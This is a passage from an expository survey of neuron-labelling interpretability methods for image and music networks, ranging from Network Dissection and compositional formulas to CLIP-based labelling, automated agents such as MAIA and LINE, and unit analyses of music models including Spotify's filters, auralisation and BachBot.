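To check the labels, Bau and colleagues used descriptions that people had written for the units of the scene-trained AlexNet, and kept only the units with a description that raters judged valid. Other raters then saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, together with a phrase, and said whether the phrase described most of the regions. Each phrase came from either a person or Network Dissection, and the raters did not know which.

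Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work, break the results down by type of concept. The table gives the main types, counted by the human descriptions:

| Layer | Units with a valid description | Colour | Texture | Object | Program's labels accepted | Human labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
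| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 71% | 91% |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last three. Network Dissection's own labels show the same broad pattern. Texture units' share of the described units is highest in the second layer, but their number rises until the fourth.

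The order is similar in a deeper network. In 2020, Bau and colleagues found that units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. Units two layers earlier matched only 28 kinds of object but 25 kinds of part, more kinds of part than in any other layer.

Raters accepted the program's labels least often in the first layer, where Broden has few suitable words. Its texture labels were weak throughout. Raters accepted 26 per cent of them in the first layer and 39 per cent in the fifth, compared with 68 and 96 per cent of the human labels for texture units. Both groups were small, with 19 texture units in the first layer and 23 in the fifth.

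The comparison somewhat favours the human labels, because it included only units whose human descriptions raters had already approved. It also leaves out units that people could not describe. In the fifth layer, 71 per cent of the 194 units included is about 138 units, or 54 per cent of the whole layer. Raters saw only strongly activating images, so their approval supports a claim about what a unit responds to most strongly, not a claim that the unit detects the concept.

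The layer findings depend partly on the threshold above which a unit counts as active. When Zhou and colleagues lowered it, so that units were active at more positions, more of the labels became colours, textures and large regions. At the strict threshold, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a loose one the best label for both was the colour brown. Zhou and colleagues defend the strict threshold because it brings out what distinguishes one unit from another. That is a good reason, but it means that a label such as "horse" describes only the unit's strongest activations.

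### From single words to formulas

Some units respond to things that no single Broden label covers. Zhou and colleagues mention the corner of a room, which has no label, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is more specific than any label. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tried to describe more of a unit's behaviour by combining labels with AND, OR and NOT.

One of their units has the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The invented unit from before, which is active on 5,000 positions, can show how such a formula raises the score:

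| Formula | Positions covered | Overlap with the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 20,000 | 3,000 | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 24,000 | 4,000 | 0.16 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 12,000 | 3,600 | 0.27 |

Adding "river" brings in 4,000 more positions, and the unit is active on 1,000 of them. Excluding blue then removes 12,000 positions, and the unit is active on 400 of them. Part of the gain in IoU comes simply from making the region smaller, because a region of 24,000 positions can reach an IoU of at most 0.21 with this unit, while a region of 12,000 can reach 0.42.

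With 1,105 concepts and three ways of joining them, there are about 12 billion formulas of three concepts, too many to score, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. The program scores all the single concepts and keeps the best ten. It then joins each of these to every other concept in every permitted way, scores the results and again keeps the best ten. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

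They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The concepts included scenes, objects, parts and colours, but not textures. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, a 68 per cent increase.

For some units, the formula clearly improves on the single label. The best single label for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excludes football fields and railings, has an IoU of 0.17. "Sports ground" summarizes the unit better than "bullring" does.

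Mu and Andreas also read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 69 per cent described a meaningful combination and 31 per cent were polysemantic. In 50 of the 88 meaningful cases, the words named related things, such as different kinds of tower. In 28, the words named unrelated things that look alike. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for example, seems to describe vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The other ten were narrower versions of a label, such as water that is not blue.

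### Formulas for weaker activations

These formulas still describe only the top 0.5 per cent of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's activations above zero into five ranges and searched for a formula of up to three concepts to describe each range.

In the lowest range, the formulas were mostly lists of colours or very common things, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas recurred across units. La Rosa and colleagues then ran the search on untrained networks, whose weights are random, and got formulas of this kind in every range. They concluded that the search returns these "default labels" when there is nothing specific to find. In the trained ResNet-18, the search gave default labels to 93 per cent of the lowest ranges, 37 per cent of the second-lowest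 and almost none of the upper three.

Above that level, some units became more specific as activation rose. One unit's formulas described streets in increasingly particular settings. Another unit's formulas named a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different activation ranges. La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as polysemantic if the formulas for its ranges were unrelated. About 85 per cent of 128 units met that definition, compared with the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas found at the top of the range. Whether formulas are related is a matter of judgement, and La Rosa and colleagues offer their figure only as an indication. Still, it suggests that many units with a coherent label at the top would not keep it over their whole range.

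### Does a longer formula explain the unit or only fit it?

A higher IoU is weak evidence that a formula is a better explanation, because the search picks formulas by their IoU. Allowing more concepts in a formula gives the search more chances to raise the score. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, found that three-concept formulas had a higher IoU than single labels for 99.8 per cent of the units in a ResNet-18.

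Makinwa and colleagues proposed a different test, which takes the images containing the labelled thing and measures the share in which the unit is active on it. By this measure, the formula scored higher than the single label for 43 per cent of the units, and the label scored higher for 56 per cent. In AlexNet, the formula scored higher for 61 per cent. But the measure is a form of recall, so it is biased towards narrow labels. For example, "dog" has perfect recall for a unit that responds to all pets. The results show that the advantage of long formulas depends on the score, but not that short labels are better explanations.

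The default labels are stronger evidence that a formula can match a unit's activity without explaining what the unit responds to. In the ResNet-18, the average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest, so the least informative formulas had the best scores. Much of this difference comes from the size of the regions, since large regions overlap more by chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover a random half of an image overlap on a quarter of it and together cover three quarters, which gives an IoU of 0.33. A score therefore means little until it is compared with the score expected from chance or an untrained network.

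Different formulas can also fit a unit almost equally well, so a small difference in IoU can decide which one describes it. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU for a given length. With Broden's overlapping labels, beam search had returned a different formula from the optimal search for 9 per cent of units in a ResNet-18, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet-161. For the ResNet-18 units where the two differed, the optimal search raised the average IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077.

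A formula can suggest behaviour that the dataset can't test. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no examples of these, so there is no evidence for this. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has the same IoU and doesn't suggest that the unit ignores them.

Correctly predicting something the search did not use, such as the effect of altering a photograph, supports a formula more than another few hundredths of IoU. Mu and Andreas tested a unit that responds to water that is not blue and contributes strongly to the category "swimming hole". If "not blue" matters, making the water blue should make the network less likely to choose that category. When they made the water blue in a photograph, the network's answer changed from "swimming hole" to "grotto", and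 several other networks did the same. They also pasted an igloo into a corridor, because a unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to igloos, and the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Mu and Andreas chose these few examples and measured the network's answer rather than the unit's activation, and they warn against treating formulas as causal proof.

Other formulas are long only because the dataset lacks the right word, as with vertical rails. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user supply the words and use a segmentation network to outline each concept in the images. Using the same vocabulary as a hand-labelled dataset, they obtained an average IoU of 0.079 for the highest activations of a ResNet-18, compared with 0.070 using the human outlines. This shows that the method can work without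 hand-drawn outlines, although someone still has to think of "vertical rails" and add it to the list. Despite the higher score, the automatic outlines are not necessarily more accurate than the human ones, because the segmentation network and the ResNet-18 can make the same mistakes.

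## How do programs describe an image unit in free text?

Even with formulas, a unit whose concept is missing from the list gets the nearest available label or none. Some patterns are also hard to express by combining listed words. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a unit in a scene network that is active on patches of grass near animals but not on other grass. The formula "grass AND animal" doesn't capture this, because it covers only positions that have both labels.

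Starting in 2022, researchers turned to models that connect images with language to describe units. These models can name far more things than earlier methods, but they have their own biases and gaps, so part of a label may come from the describing model rather than the unit.

### A captioner trained on human descriptions

The program that Hernandez and colleagues built, MILAN, learns from people's descriptions and then writes its own.

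1. For each unit, find the 15 images that activate it most, and mark the regions where its activation is in the top 1 per cent.
2. Ask people what the marked regions have in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, which included image classifiers, image generators and a self-supervised transformer.
3. Train a captioner on the answers to estimate $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give description $d$ to a set of marked regions $E$. Train a second model to estimate $p(d)$, the probability of that description for any unit.
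4. For a new unit, take the captioner's 50 best candidates and keep the one with the highest score:

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The second term lowers the score of descriptions that people use for many different units. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.2 for this unit and 0.1 for units in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.02 and 0.001. With $\lambda$ = 1, "grass near animals" scores higher because it is 20 times as likely for this unit as for units in general, while "animals" is only twice as likely. But this setting also penalises common words such as "the", which made the sentences clumsy, so Hernandez and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ to 0.2. The lower value makes the text more readable, but it can also favour broader descriptions, as it does here with "animals".

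To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues left one network out of the training data and compared MILAN's descriptions of that network's units with descriptions written by people. On BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 for four image classifiers, and Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. They call this a sanity check, and it can't be much more than that, because the people had also seen only 15 images per unit.

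Some of MILAN's mistakes come from concepts that were rare or absent in its training descriptions. People described one unit as responding to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects, but MILAN called it "noodle dishes". It called a unit for sea life "similar color patterns" and a unit for crowds "athletes", which describes the surroundings of the marked regions. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) argue in *CoSy* that the need for a dataset of such descriptions limits MILAN's use on other tasks.

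The descriptions can still be useful. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photographs, half of which had the name of the correct category written in a corner. Its accuracy was 58.8 per cent on test photographs with random names in the corner, compared with 69.9 per cent on photographs without the random names. MILAN identified 300 of the 1,024 units they examined as responding to text. Removing 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 points, while removing units chosen without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point. They had used the photographs with random names to decide how many units to remove, and without doing so the gain was 3.1 points.

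### Matching activations to words

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided collecting descriptions by using CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its training brought the embeddings of matching images and texts close together. The inner product of an image's embedding $I_i$ and a word's embedding $T_t$ therefore measures how well the word fits the image:

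$$P_{i,t} = I_i \cdot T_t$$

For each candidate word, this gives one number per probe image. The unit also has one number per image, its average activation $q_i$. CLIP-Dissect labels the unit with the word whose numbers are most similar to the unit's. The candidate words still come from a list, but adding to it only requires editing a text file. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words. Researchers later used the same idea to build a method for audio networks.

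The result depends heavily on how the program measures similarity. An obvious choice is the cosine:

$$\cos(t) = \frac{\sum_i q_i P_{i,t}}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i P_{i,t}^2}}$$

Here is an invented case with four images and two words, for a unit that responds to stripes:

| Image | Activation | Fit with "stripes" | Fit with "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 4 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| striped shirt | 4 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
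| horse | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| brick wall | 0 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The cosine is 0.85 for "stripes" and 0.89 for "zebra", so the unit gets the wrong label. The brick wall causes the error because it doesn't activate the unit, and so adds nothing to the numerator, but its fit with "stripes" increases the denominator. Without the wall, the cosine would be 0.96 for "stripes" and 0.92 for "zebra".

Oikarinen and Weng got much better results by considering only the set $B$ of images that activate the unit most:

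$$\sum_{x \in B} \log p(t \mid x) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to word $t$ among the candidates for image $x$. It is proportional to $e^{aP}$, where $a$ is a constant. The second term penalises words that fit many units in the layer, much as in MILAN. With $a$ = 10, CLIP assigns "stripes" a probability of 0.40 and "zebra" 0.60 for the zebra image, and 0.69 and 0.31 for the shirt. The products are 0.28 for "stripes" and 0.19 for "zebra", so "stripes" scores higher if both words fit the layer's other units equally well.

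Each output unit of a ResNet-50 has a known label, the name of one of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. With those names as candidates, the cosine picked the right one for 15.9 per cent of the units and the measure above for 87 per cent. A refinement called SoftWPMI, which gives lower-ranked images slightly less weight, reached 95 per cent. But SoftWPMI uses only the top 100 images, or 0.2 per cent of the 50,000 in that test. When Oikarinen and Weng checked lower-ranked images for some hidden units, the labels fitted the top 0.1 per cent well, but many images from the top 1 and 5 per cent were only loosely related.

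Labels for hidden units are also harder to check, because nobody knows the right answer. Two evaluators compared the labels of 500 hidden units with each unit's top ten images and gave them 65.5 per cent of the possible marks, counting a partial fit as half. In a larger study, online workers rated the labels 3.57 out of 5 on average, but they also rated randomly chosen words 2.61.

CLIP-Dissect doesn't use the activation map, so it has no information about which part of an image activates the unit. It labelled one first-layer unit "zebra" when the unit probably responds to stripes, and another "underwater" when "blue" would be closer. It completely missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds. CLIP's wide knowledge can help the program label things that are missing from the image collection. Using a collection with no pictures of dogs, it still found the right breed for 46 of 118 output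 units that stand for dog breeds. Labels found this way need checking against real examples, because they aren't based on photographs of the things they name.

### Testing a description on new images

In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) introduced Describe-and-Dissect, which also works without a preset list of concepts. The method adds close-up crops of the most active regions to the probe images. An image captioner describes the images that activate the unit most, and the language model GPT-3.5 summarises the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then makes ten pictures for each candidate, and the program runs them through the network. The program favours the candidate whose pictures activate the unit most and resemble the original top images.

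This last step can expose coincidences in the probe dataset, such as dogs that always appear on lawns. In one study, online raters chose Describe-and-Dissect's description as the best more than twice as often as the strongest rival method's. But Describe-and-Dissect tests its five candidate descriptions only once, so it can't recover if all five are wrong.

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues made the process repeatable in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). Their agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a model that takes both images and text, to write and run small Python programs.

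1. Retrieve the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most.
2. Propose a description, and generate or edit images that would test it.
3. Measure the unit's activation on these images.
4. Revise the description and repeat, or stop and report it.

When a unit seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can test whether the bow tie itself matters by generating images of bow ties on a pet and on a child, or by replacing the bow tie in a photograph with a plain shirt.

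Rott Shaham and colleagues applied MAIA to 100 units in each of three networks: ResNet-152, the self-supervised transformer DINO and CLIP's image encoder. They used the descriptions to generate new pictures that should activate each unit. Pictures based on MAIA's descriptions produced higher activations than those based on MILAN's in all three networks, and often about the same activations as those based on descriptions by human experts with the same tools.

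MAIA was also tested on 85 artificial units built with known answers, such as one that responds to trains or instruments, and one that responds to dogs only when there is a leash. Judges who saw the right answer preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73 per cent of the time and to an expert's 53 per cent of the time. These units respond only to simple concepts that an object-detection program can find. The result therefore shows that MAIA can find a clear concept when a unit has one, but a real unit may not have one.

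MAIA tends to look for evidence that confirms its current description, and to draw conclusions from too few images. To reduce the bias, it can use a fresh copy of GPT-4V, with no record of the earlier experiments, to describe the results. Its image tools also sometimes fail, for example by leaving in an object that they should have replaced. A better image generator improved the descriptions, which suggests that the tools were limiting their quality. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA still needs human supervision.

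The approach is still in use. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools for a newer describing model. *AnyBottle* (October 2026) runs MAIA with models small enough to run locally and prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds. The instructions favour experiments with one to three prompts or edits, so small samples are still a concern. In neuroscience, *Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop of descriptions and generated images to computer models of neurons in monkey visual cortex.

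### Searching for the label with the highest activation

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. It keeps a scored list of labels for each unit, starting with the names of the five ImageNet categories that activate it most and five random ones. In each of ten rounds, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, uses this list to propose a new label. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the label's score is the unit's average activation on them. At the end, the language model proposes a broader label that summarizes the best three. The label with the highest score becomes the unit's description.

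Zaigrajew and colleagues used the CoSy benchmark to test 100 units in a late layer of each of six networks. CoSy compares a unit's activations on generated pictures of its label with its activations on control images. The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that a picture of the label activates the unit more than a control image does. Guessing would give 0.5. INVERT is an earlier method that chooses labels by their AUC on annotated images.

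| Network | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| DINOv3 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

A software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect's results on the last two networks, which are transformers. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the method's weak results elsewhere to the crops, which can be so hard to make out that the captioner produces phrases as vague as "various perched creatures".

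LINE has an advantage in this test because it chooses labels by their activation on generated pictures, and the benchmark uses the same generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. They also measured the correlation between how well a label fits real photographs and how strongly the unit responds to them. LINE had the highest average correlation, but it was only 0.047, compared with 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. Describe-and-Dissect did better than LINE on both networks trained on Places365. LINE's lead is therefore much clearer for strong activations than for the whole range, though these results don't show how far to trust either measure.

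The language model supplied the winning label for 25 per cent of units on average, so most labels came from the original ImageNet list. For one unit, LINE replaced the label "pool table" with "weightlifting". The broader summary "table-based exercise" captured more of what the top labels had in common, but it scored lower because the scoring rule favours whatever activates the unit most. LINE is a form of activation maximisation that changes words instead of pixels, so it can pass over a broader label that would cover more of a unit's behaviour. For a polysemantic unit, it may explore only one of several concepts. It can also miss a concept that is far from anything on the starting list or that the generator can't draw.

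### Subtracting what similar images share

A model that describes a unit from the images that activate it most can easily name something those images share only by coincidence. FALCON, a method introduced in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023), addresses this by also using similar images that do not activate the unit.

FALCON takes the images that activate a unit most, crops them to the most active region, uses CLIP to find matching captions in a collection of 400 million, and scores the words in those captions. For one unit, the highest-scoring words were "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" (a breed with a corded coat) and "corded". FALCON discarded "white" and "dog" because similar images with low activation also produced them. Kalibhat and colleagues found that fewer than 20 per cent of the units in the layers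 they studied could be explained individually, and turned to groups of units instead.

Deleting a word altogether is a blunt step, because the word may be partly right. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, subtract the shared content from the embeddings instead. For each of a unit's top 30 images $x^+$, they find the most similar image $x^-$ that activates the unit less than average. If $\phi$ is the CLIP embedding, scaled to length 1, the corrected embedding is

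$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product and $\gamma$ sets how much to subtract. The program adds up the corrected embeddings, giving more weight to images with higher activation, and chooses the label whose embedding fits the total best.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for "carton" and one for "cat", and a unit responds to cartons. A photograph of a cat in a carton has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), so "cat" fits it better. The similar image, a cat without a carton, has the embedding (0, 1). The inner product of the two embeddings is 0.8, and with $\gamma$ = 1 the subtraction leaves (0.6, 0), which fits only "carton".

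Bouanani and colleagues tested 200 units from each of four sets: ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and two sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP's activations. Their main measure was a unit's average activation on generated pictures of its label, divided by its highest activation on the probe dataset. This ratio was on average 6 per cent higher for their labels than for CLIP-Dissect's, and 14 per cent higher than for those from SemanticLens, the method they extended, which does no subtraction.

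Better candidate labels mattered at least as much for ResNet-50. With category names from a larger version of ImageNet as candidates, CLIP-Dissect scored 31.1 per cent and the new method scored 34.4. Bouanani and colleagues then showed a vision-language model the top images beside the similar images that activated the unit weakly, and asked what distinguished the two groups. Adding the model's answers to the candidates raised the scores to 38.9 and 41.2 per cent. CLIP-Dissect's score rose to 36.4 per cent, most of its improvement, when the model saw only the top images.

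As with LINE, the gains are clearest for strong activations. On real photographs, the new method's labels had an average correlation of 0.24 with activation, compared with 0.28 for Linear Explanations, a method that fits labels to a unit's whole range of activations. Both 2026 methods improve on CLIP-Dissect, but they were tested on different units and neither paper's main comparison includes the other method, so it isn't clear which is better.

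Subtraction can also remove the concept itself. For a feature that responds to elephants, the similar images showed other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting them removed much of what elephants share with other animals, and the program chose "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma$ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

The same problem arose with photographs of skin lesions, which look so alike that the average similarity between the two sets of images was 0.96. With only eight diagnoses as candidate labels, full subtraction gave a correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. With additional labels that GPT-5.2 generated from both sets, half subtraction reached 0.25, and CLIP-Dissect reached 0.23 with the same kind of labels. For one feature, several methods gave the label "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photographs were taken. The similar images were also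 close-ups of this kind, and after subtraction the label was "longitudinal nail streaks".

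## Which musical events do units in music networks respond to?

Top-activating examples work for music much as they do for photographs, but a person has to listen to them. Sander Dieleman used this method in 2014 as an intern at Spotify and described the results in *Recommending music on Spotify with deep learning*.

Spotify's recommendations relied mainly on collaborative filtering, which compares users' listening histories. If the same people play two songs, the songs are probably similar. The method turns these histories into a list of numbers for each song, but it can't do this for a song nobody has played. Dieleman therefore trained networks to predict 40 such numbers from the sound alone. He took 30-second excerpts from the middle of the million most popular tracks and used about half of them for training. The training data did not include the names of any instruments, chords or genres.

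### Playlists for single filters

One of the networks had four convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 256 filters in the first layer. Dieleman picked some interesting-looking filters and made a playlist for each of the ten tracks that activated it most, from a test set of nearly half a million.

| Filter | Ranked by | What the tracks seemed to share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | peak activation | vibrato singing |
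| 242 | peak activation | ringing ambience |
| 250 | peak activation | voices singing a major third apart |
| 253 | peak activation | bass drums |
| 1 | average activation | noise and guitar distortion |
| 2 | average activation | a low B flat, sometimes an A |
| 4 | average activation | low drones |
| 28 | average activation | an A chord |

A first-layer filter in this network has one activation per moment, so ranking the tracks requires reducing each excerpt's activations to a single number, such as the peak or the average. Suppose each excerpt has 100 moments. In one track, a drum stroke gives the filter an activation of 10 at one moment and 0 at all the others, so the peak is 10 and the average is 0.1. In another, a held chord gives it an activation of 3 throughout, so the peak and the average are both 3. The drum stroke ranks first by peak and the chord ranks first by average, so peak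 activation suits brief events and average activation suits sustained sounds. Dieleman found the average more useful for harmonic patterns, because a high average means the filter is active for the whole excerpt.

The playlists for the first-layer filters mixed many genres, which suggests that the filters respond to simple properties of the sound. Their weights also suggest this. Many filters have parallel bands at different frequencies, the pattern that a pitched sound makes in a spectrogram. In some filters the bands slant up or down, as they would for a rising or falling pitch, and Dieleman found that these filters tend to respond to human voices.

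He doubted several of his own labels. Filter 28 seemed to respond to both A major (A, C sharp, E) and A minor (A, C, E) chords, so it may respond only to the A and E they share. Playing only those two notes would test this. Filter 2 sometimes responded to A as well as B flat because the spectrogram's frequency bands are too wide to separate the two notes.

Dieleman was surprised to find filters for particular pitches, because he had assumed that the exact pitch of a song has little effect on who likes it. He suggested that later layers might combine filters for many pitches to detect whether a sound is pitched, or that the network might be learning which chords are common in which genres. He thought the first explanation more likely but tested neither.

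In the last hidden layer, which has 2,048 units, the playlists matched subgenres such as gospel, deep house and chiptune, a style based on the sounds of old video games. Dieleman examined about 50 of these units in detail. One playlist contained only tracks by the trance producer Armin van Buuren. Another unit, number 15, activated strongly for both choirs and smooth jazz, which makes it polysemantic. Unit 37 seemed to respond to Chinese pop, but he couldn't tell whether it responded to the sounds of the language or something else in the music.

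One person assigned all these labels by listening, and ten tracks are about 0.002 per cent of the test set. The evidence therefore supports only the claim about what activates the units most strongly.

### Turning a unit's response into sound

A playlist shows which tracks excite a unit, but a listener still has to guess which of the sounds in them matters. Zeiler and Fergus had addressed this problem for photographs with deconvolution, which runs the network backwards. With a music network, the result is a spectrogram, and most people can't identify a sound from its spectrogram. *Auralisation of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Choi, Fazekas and colleagues, 2015) proposed converting the spectrogram back into sound, and *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification* (Choi, Fazekas and Sandler, 2016) gave a fuller account. The procedure has five steps.

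1. Split a recording into frequencies with a Fourier transform, and store the strengths and the phase separately.
2. Run the strengths, which form the spectrogram, through the network.
3. Use deconvolution to turn one unit's activations back into a spectrogram.
4. Combine this spectrogram with the phase of the original recording.
5. Reverse the Fourier transform to get a waveform, and play it.

The fourth step is necessary because nobody can rebuild a waveform exactly without the phase. But since the phase is borrowed from the recording, the listener hears something closer to a filtered version of that recording than to a sound typical of the unit.

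Choi and colleagues applied the method to a network that sorts four-second clips into ballad, dance and hip-hop. They trained and tested it on clips from 8,000 songs on Naver Music, a Korean streaming service, and it reached 75 per cent accuracy. It has five convolutional layers, each with 64 units and three-by-three filters. Pooling between the layers makes each activation in a higher layer cover a larger part of the spectrogram.

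| Layer | Area behind one activation | Labels given to some of the units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 ms by 86 Hz | onsets |
| 2 | 162 ms by 151 Hz | clearer onsets, bass notes, the harmonic part of notes |
| 3 | 302 ms by 280 Hz | kick drum, onsets of voice and piano, top notes |
| 4 | 580 ms by 538 Hz | a harmonic texture |
| 5 | 1,137 ms by 1,270 Hz | textures |

The onset labels in the first layer are the most reliable, because researchers can read the weights directly. These filters respond strongly to vertical lines in the spectrogram. Other first-layer filters respond to horizontal lines, but few respond to diagonal ones. Choi and colleagues attribute this to how rarely pitch slides in music. Dieleman found slanted filters, perhaps because each of his filters covered the whole frequency range, and a slide is hard to recognise in a patch 86 Hz high.

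In the second layer, one unit roughly selected the lowest notes. Another kept the sustained, pitched part of each note and removed its onset. A third-layer unit isolated the kick drum with very good sound quality. Units became harder to label from the fourth layer on. Choi and colleagues called the fifth-layer units "textures". One was active almost only where strong percussion and harmony overlapped.

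These labels are based on limited evidence. Choi and colleagues selected about 15 of the network's 320 units to discuss, and named them by looking at and listening to projections from four excerpts: a piano piece by Bach, two pop songs and a track by Eminem. They describe the labels as interpretations. The excerpts were not the ones that activated each unit most, so the labels don't establish what each unit responds to most strongly. One fifth-layer unit was completely inactive on the Eminem track, so they suggested that it might help to identify hip-hop. But this was the only hip-hop excerpt, and any other difference between it and the other three could explain the result equally well.

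Their second, more systematic experiment used 224 synthetic signals, one for every combination of seven instrument sounds, eight kinds of chord and four keys. For each signal they computed the deconvolved spectrogram of every unit, and they correlated the spectrograms of signals that differed in only one respect. A high correlation means the change made little difference.

Changing the key had the least effect throughout the network, which makes sense for a network that classifies genres. Changing the instrument had the most effect in the first layer, and changing the chord also mattered there, but both effects shrank in deeper layers. By the fifth layer, all three changes gave similarly high correlations. Choi and colleagues conclude that the deeper units are robust to changes of key, chord and instrument.

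This is useful evidence about whole layers, but each figure is an average over 64 units, so it can't confirm the label of any one unit. Some of the trend may also be unrelated to training, because activations in deeper layers cover larger areas, which could make the projections more alike even in a network with random weights. Running the same signals through an untrained network would show how large this effect is.

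Other researchers have used activation maximisation to compute sounds from scratch. Mishra did this for a network that detects singing, and a listening study with 23 people suggested that the computed examples had characteristics of the sounds the network was trained to recognise. *Sample-level Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Music Auto-tagging Using Raw Waveforms* (2017) found that first-layer filters in a raw-waveform network responded to three distinct frequency bands, about as many as a filter three samples long can separate, but its estimates for later layers were noisy. Frequency bands are much vaguer labels than "kick drum" but easier to check. *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures* (2017) repeated the procedure with different training data and found more low-frequency filters for music than for speech.

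### Chords and cadences in Bach

Some networks work with notes instead of recordings, so they don't have to separate instruments. BachBot, for example, composes in the style of Bach's chorales, which are hymns in four parts. It is a recurrent network, which reads the notes in order and carries information from each step to the next. In *Automatic Stylistic Composition of Bach Chorales with Deep LSTM* (2017), BachBot's creators, Liang, Gotham and colleagues, followed single units while the network read a chorale.

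Unit 64 in the first layer reportedly follows dominant seventh chords in the main key closely. A dominant seventh is a tense chord that usually leads to the home chord, as G–B–D–F leads to C major. Unit 151 responds to the same kind of chord at two cadences in A minor, the chord progressions that end the second and fourth phrases.

Other labels fit these units about as well. The survey *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (2017) describes unit 64 as a detector of perfect cadences, in which the dominant chord is followed by the home chord. The unit's response to a dominant seventh that leads to a different chord would help decide between the two labels. Unit 151 might just respond to the note G sharp, since, as Liang and colleagues note, the chorale's only two G sharps are in the two A minor cadences. They call their analysis informal, say that some units were ambiguous, and suggest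 a follow-up study to test whether the matches are statistically significant.

In a later study, *Encoding of musical structures in hidden units of restricted Boltzmann machines*, Kobayashi and Watanabe (2025) looked for chords in single units and did not find them. They used a much simpler kind of network, the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has one visible layer that holds the data and one hidden layer. Every unit is either on or off, and connections run only between the layers. When researchers train such a machine on handwritten digits, some hidden units come to represent pen strokes. Kobayashi and Watanabe wanted to know whether training on music would similarly produce units for chords or short phrases.

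Their data came from 56 files of keyboard music by Bach. They cut each piece into two-bar sections and turned these into piano rolls, grids of 72 pitches by 192 time steps in which each note is a horizontal line. Each of the 13,824 cells has its own visible unit, and the hidden layer has 2,048 units.

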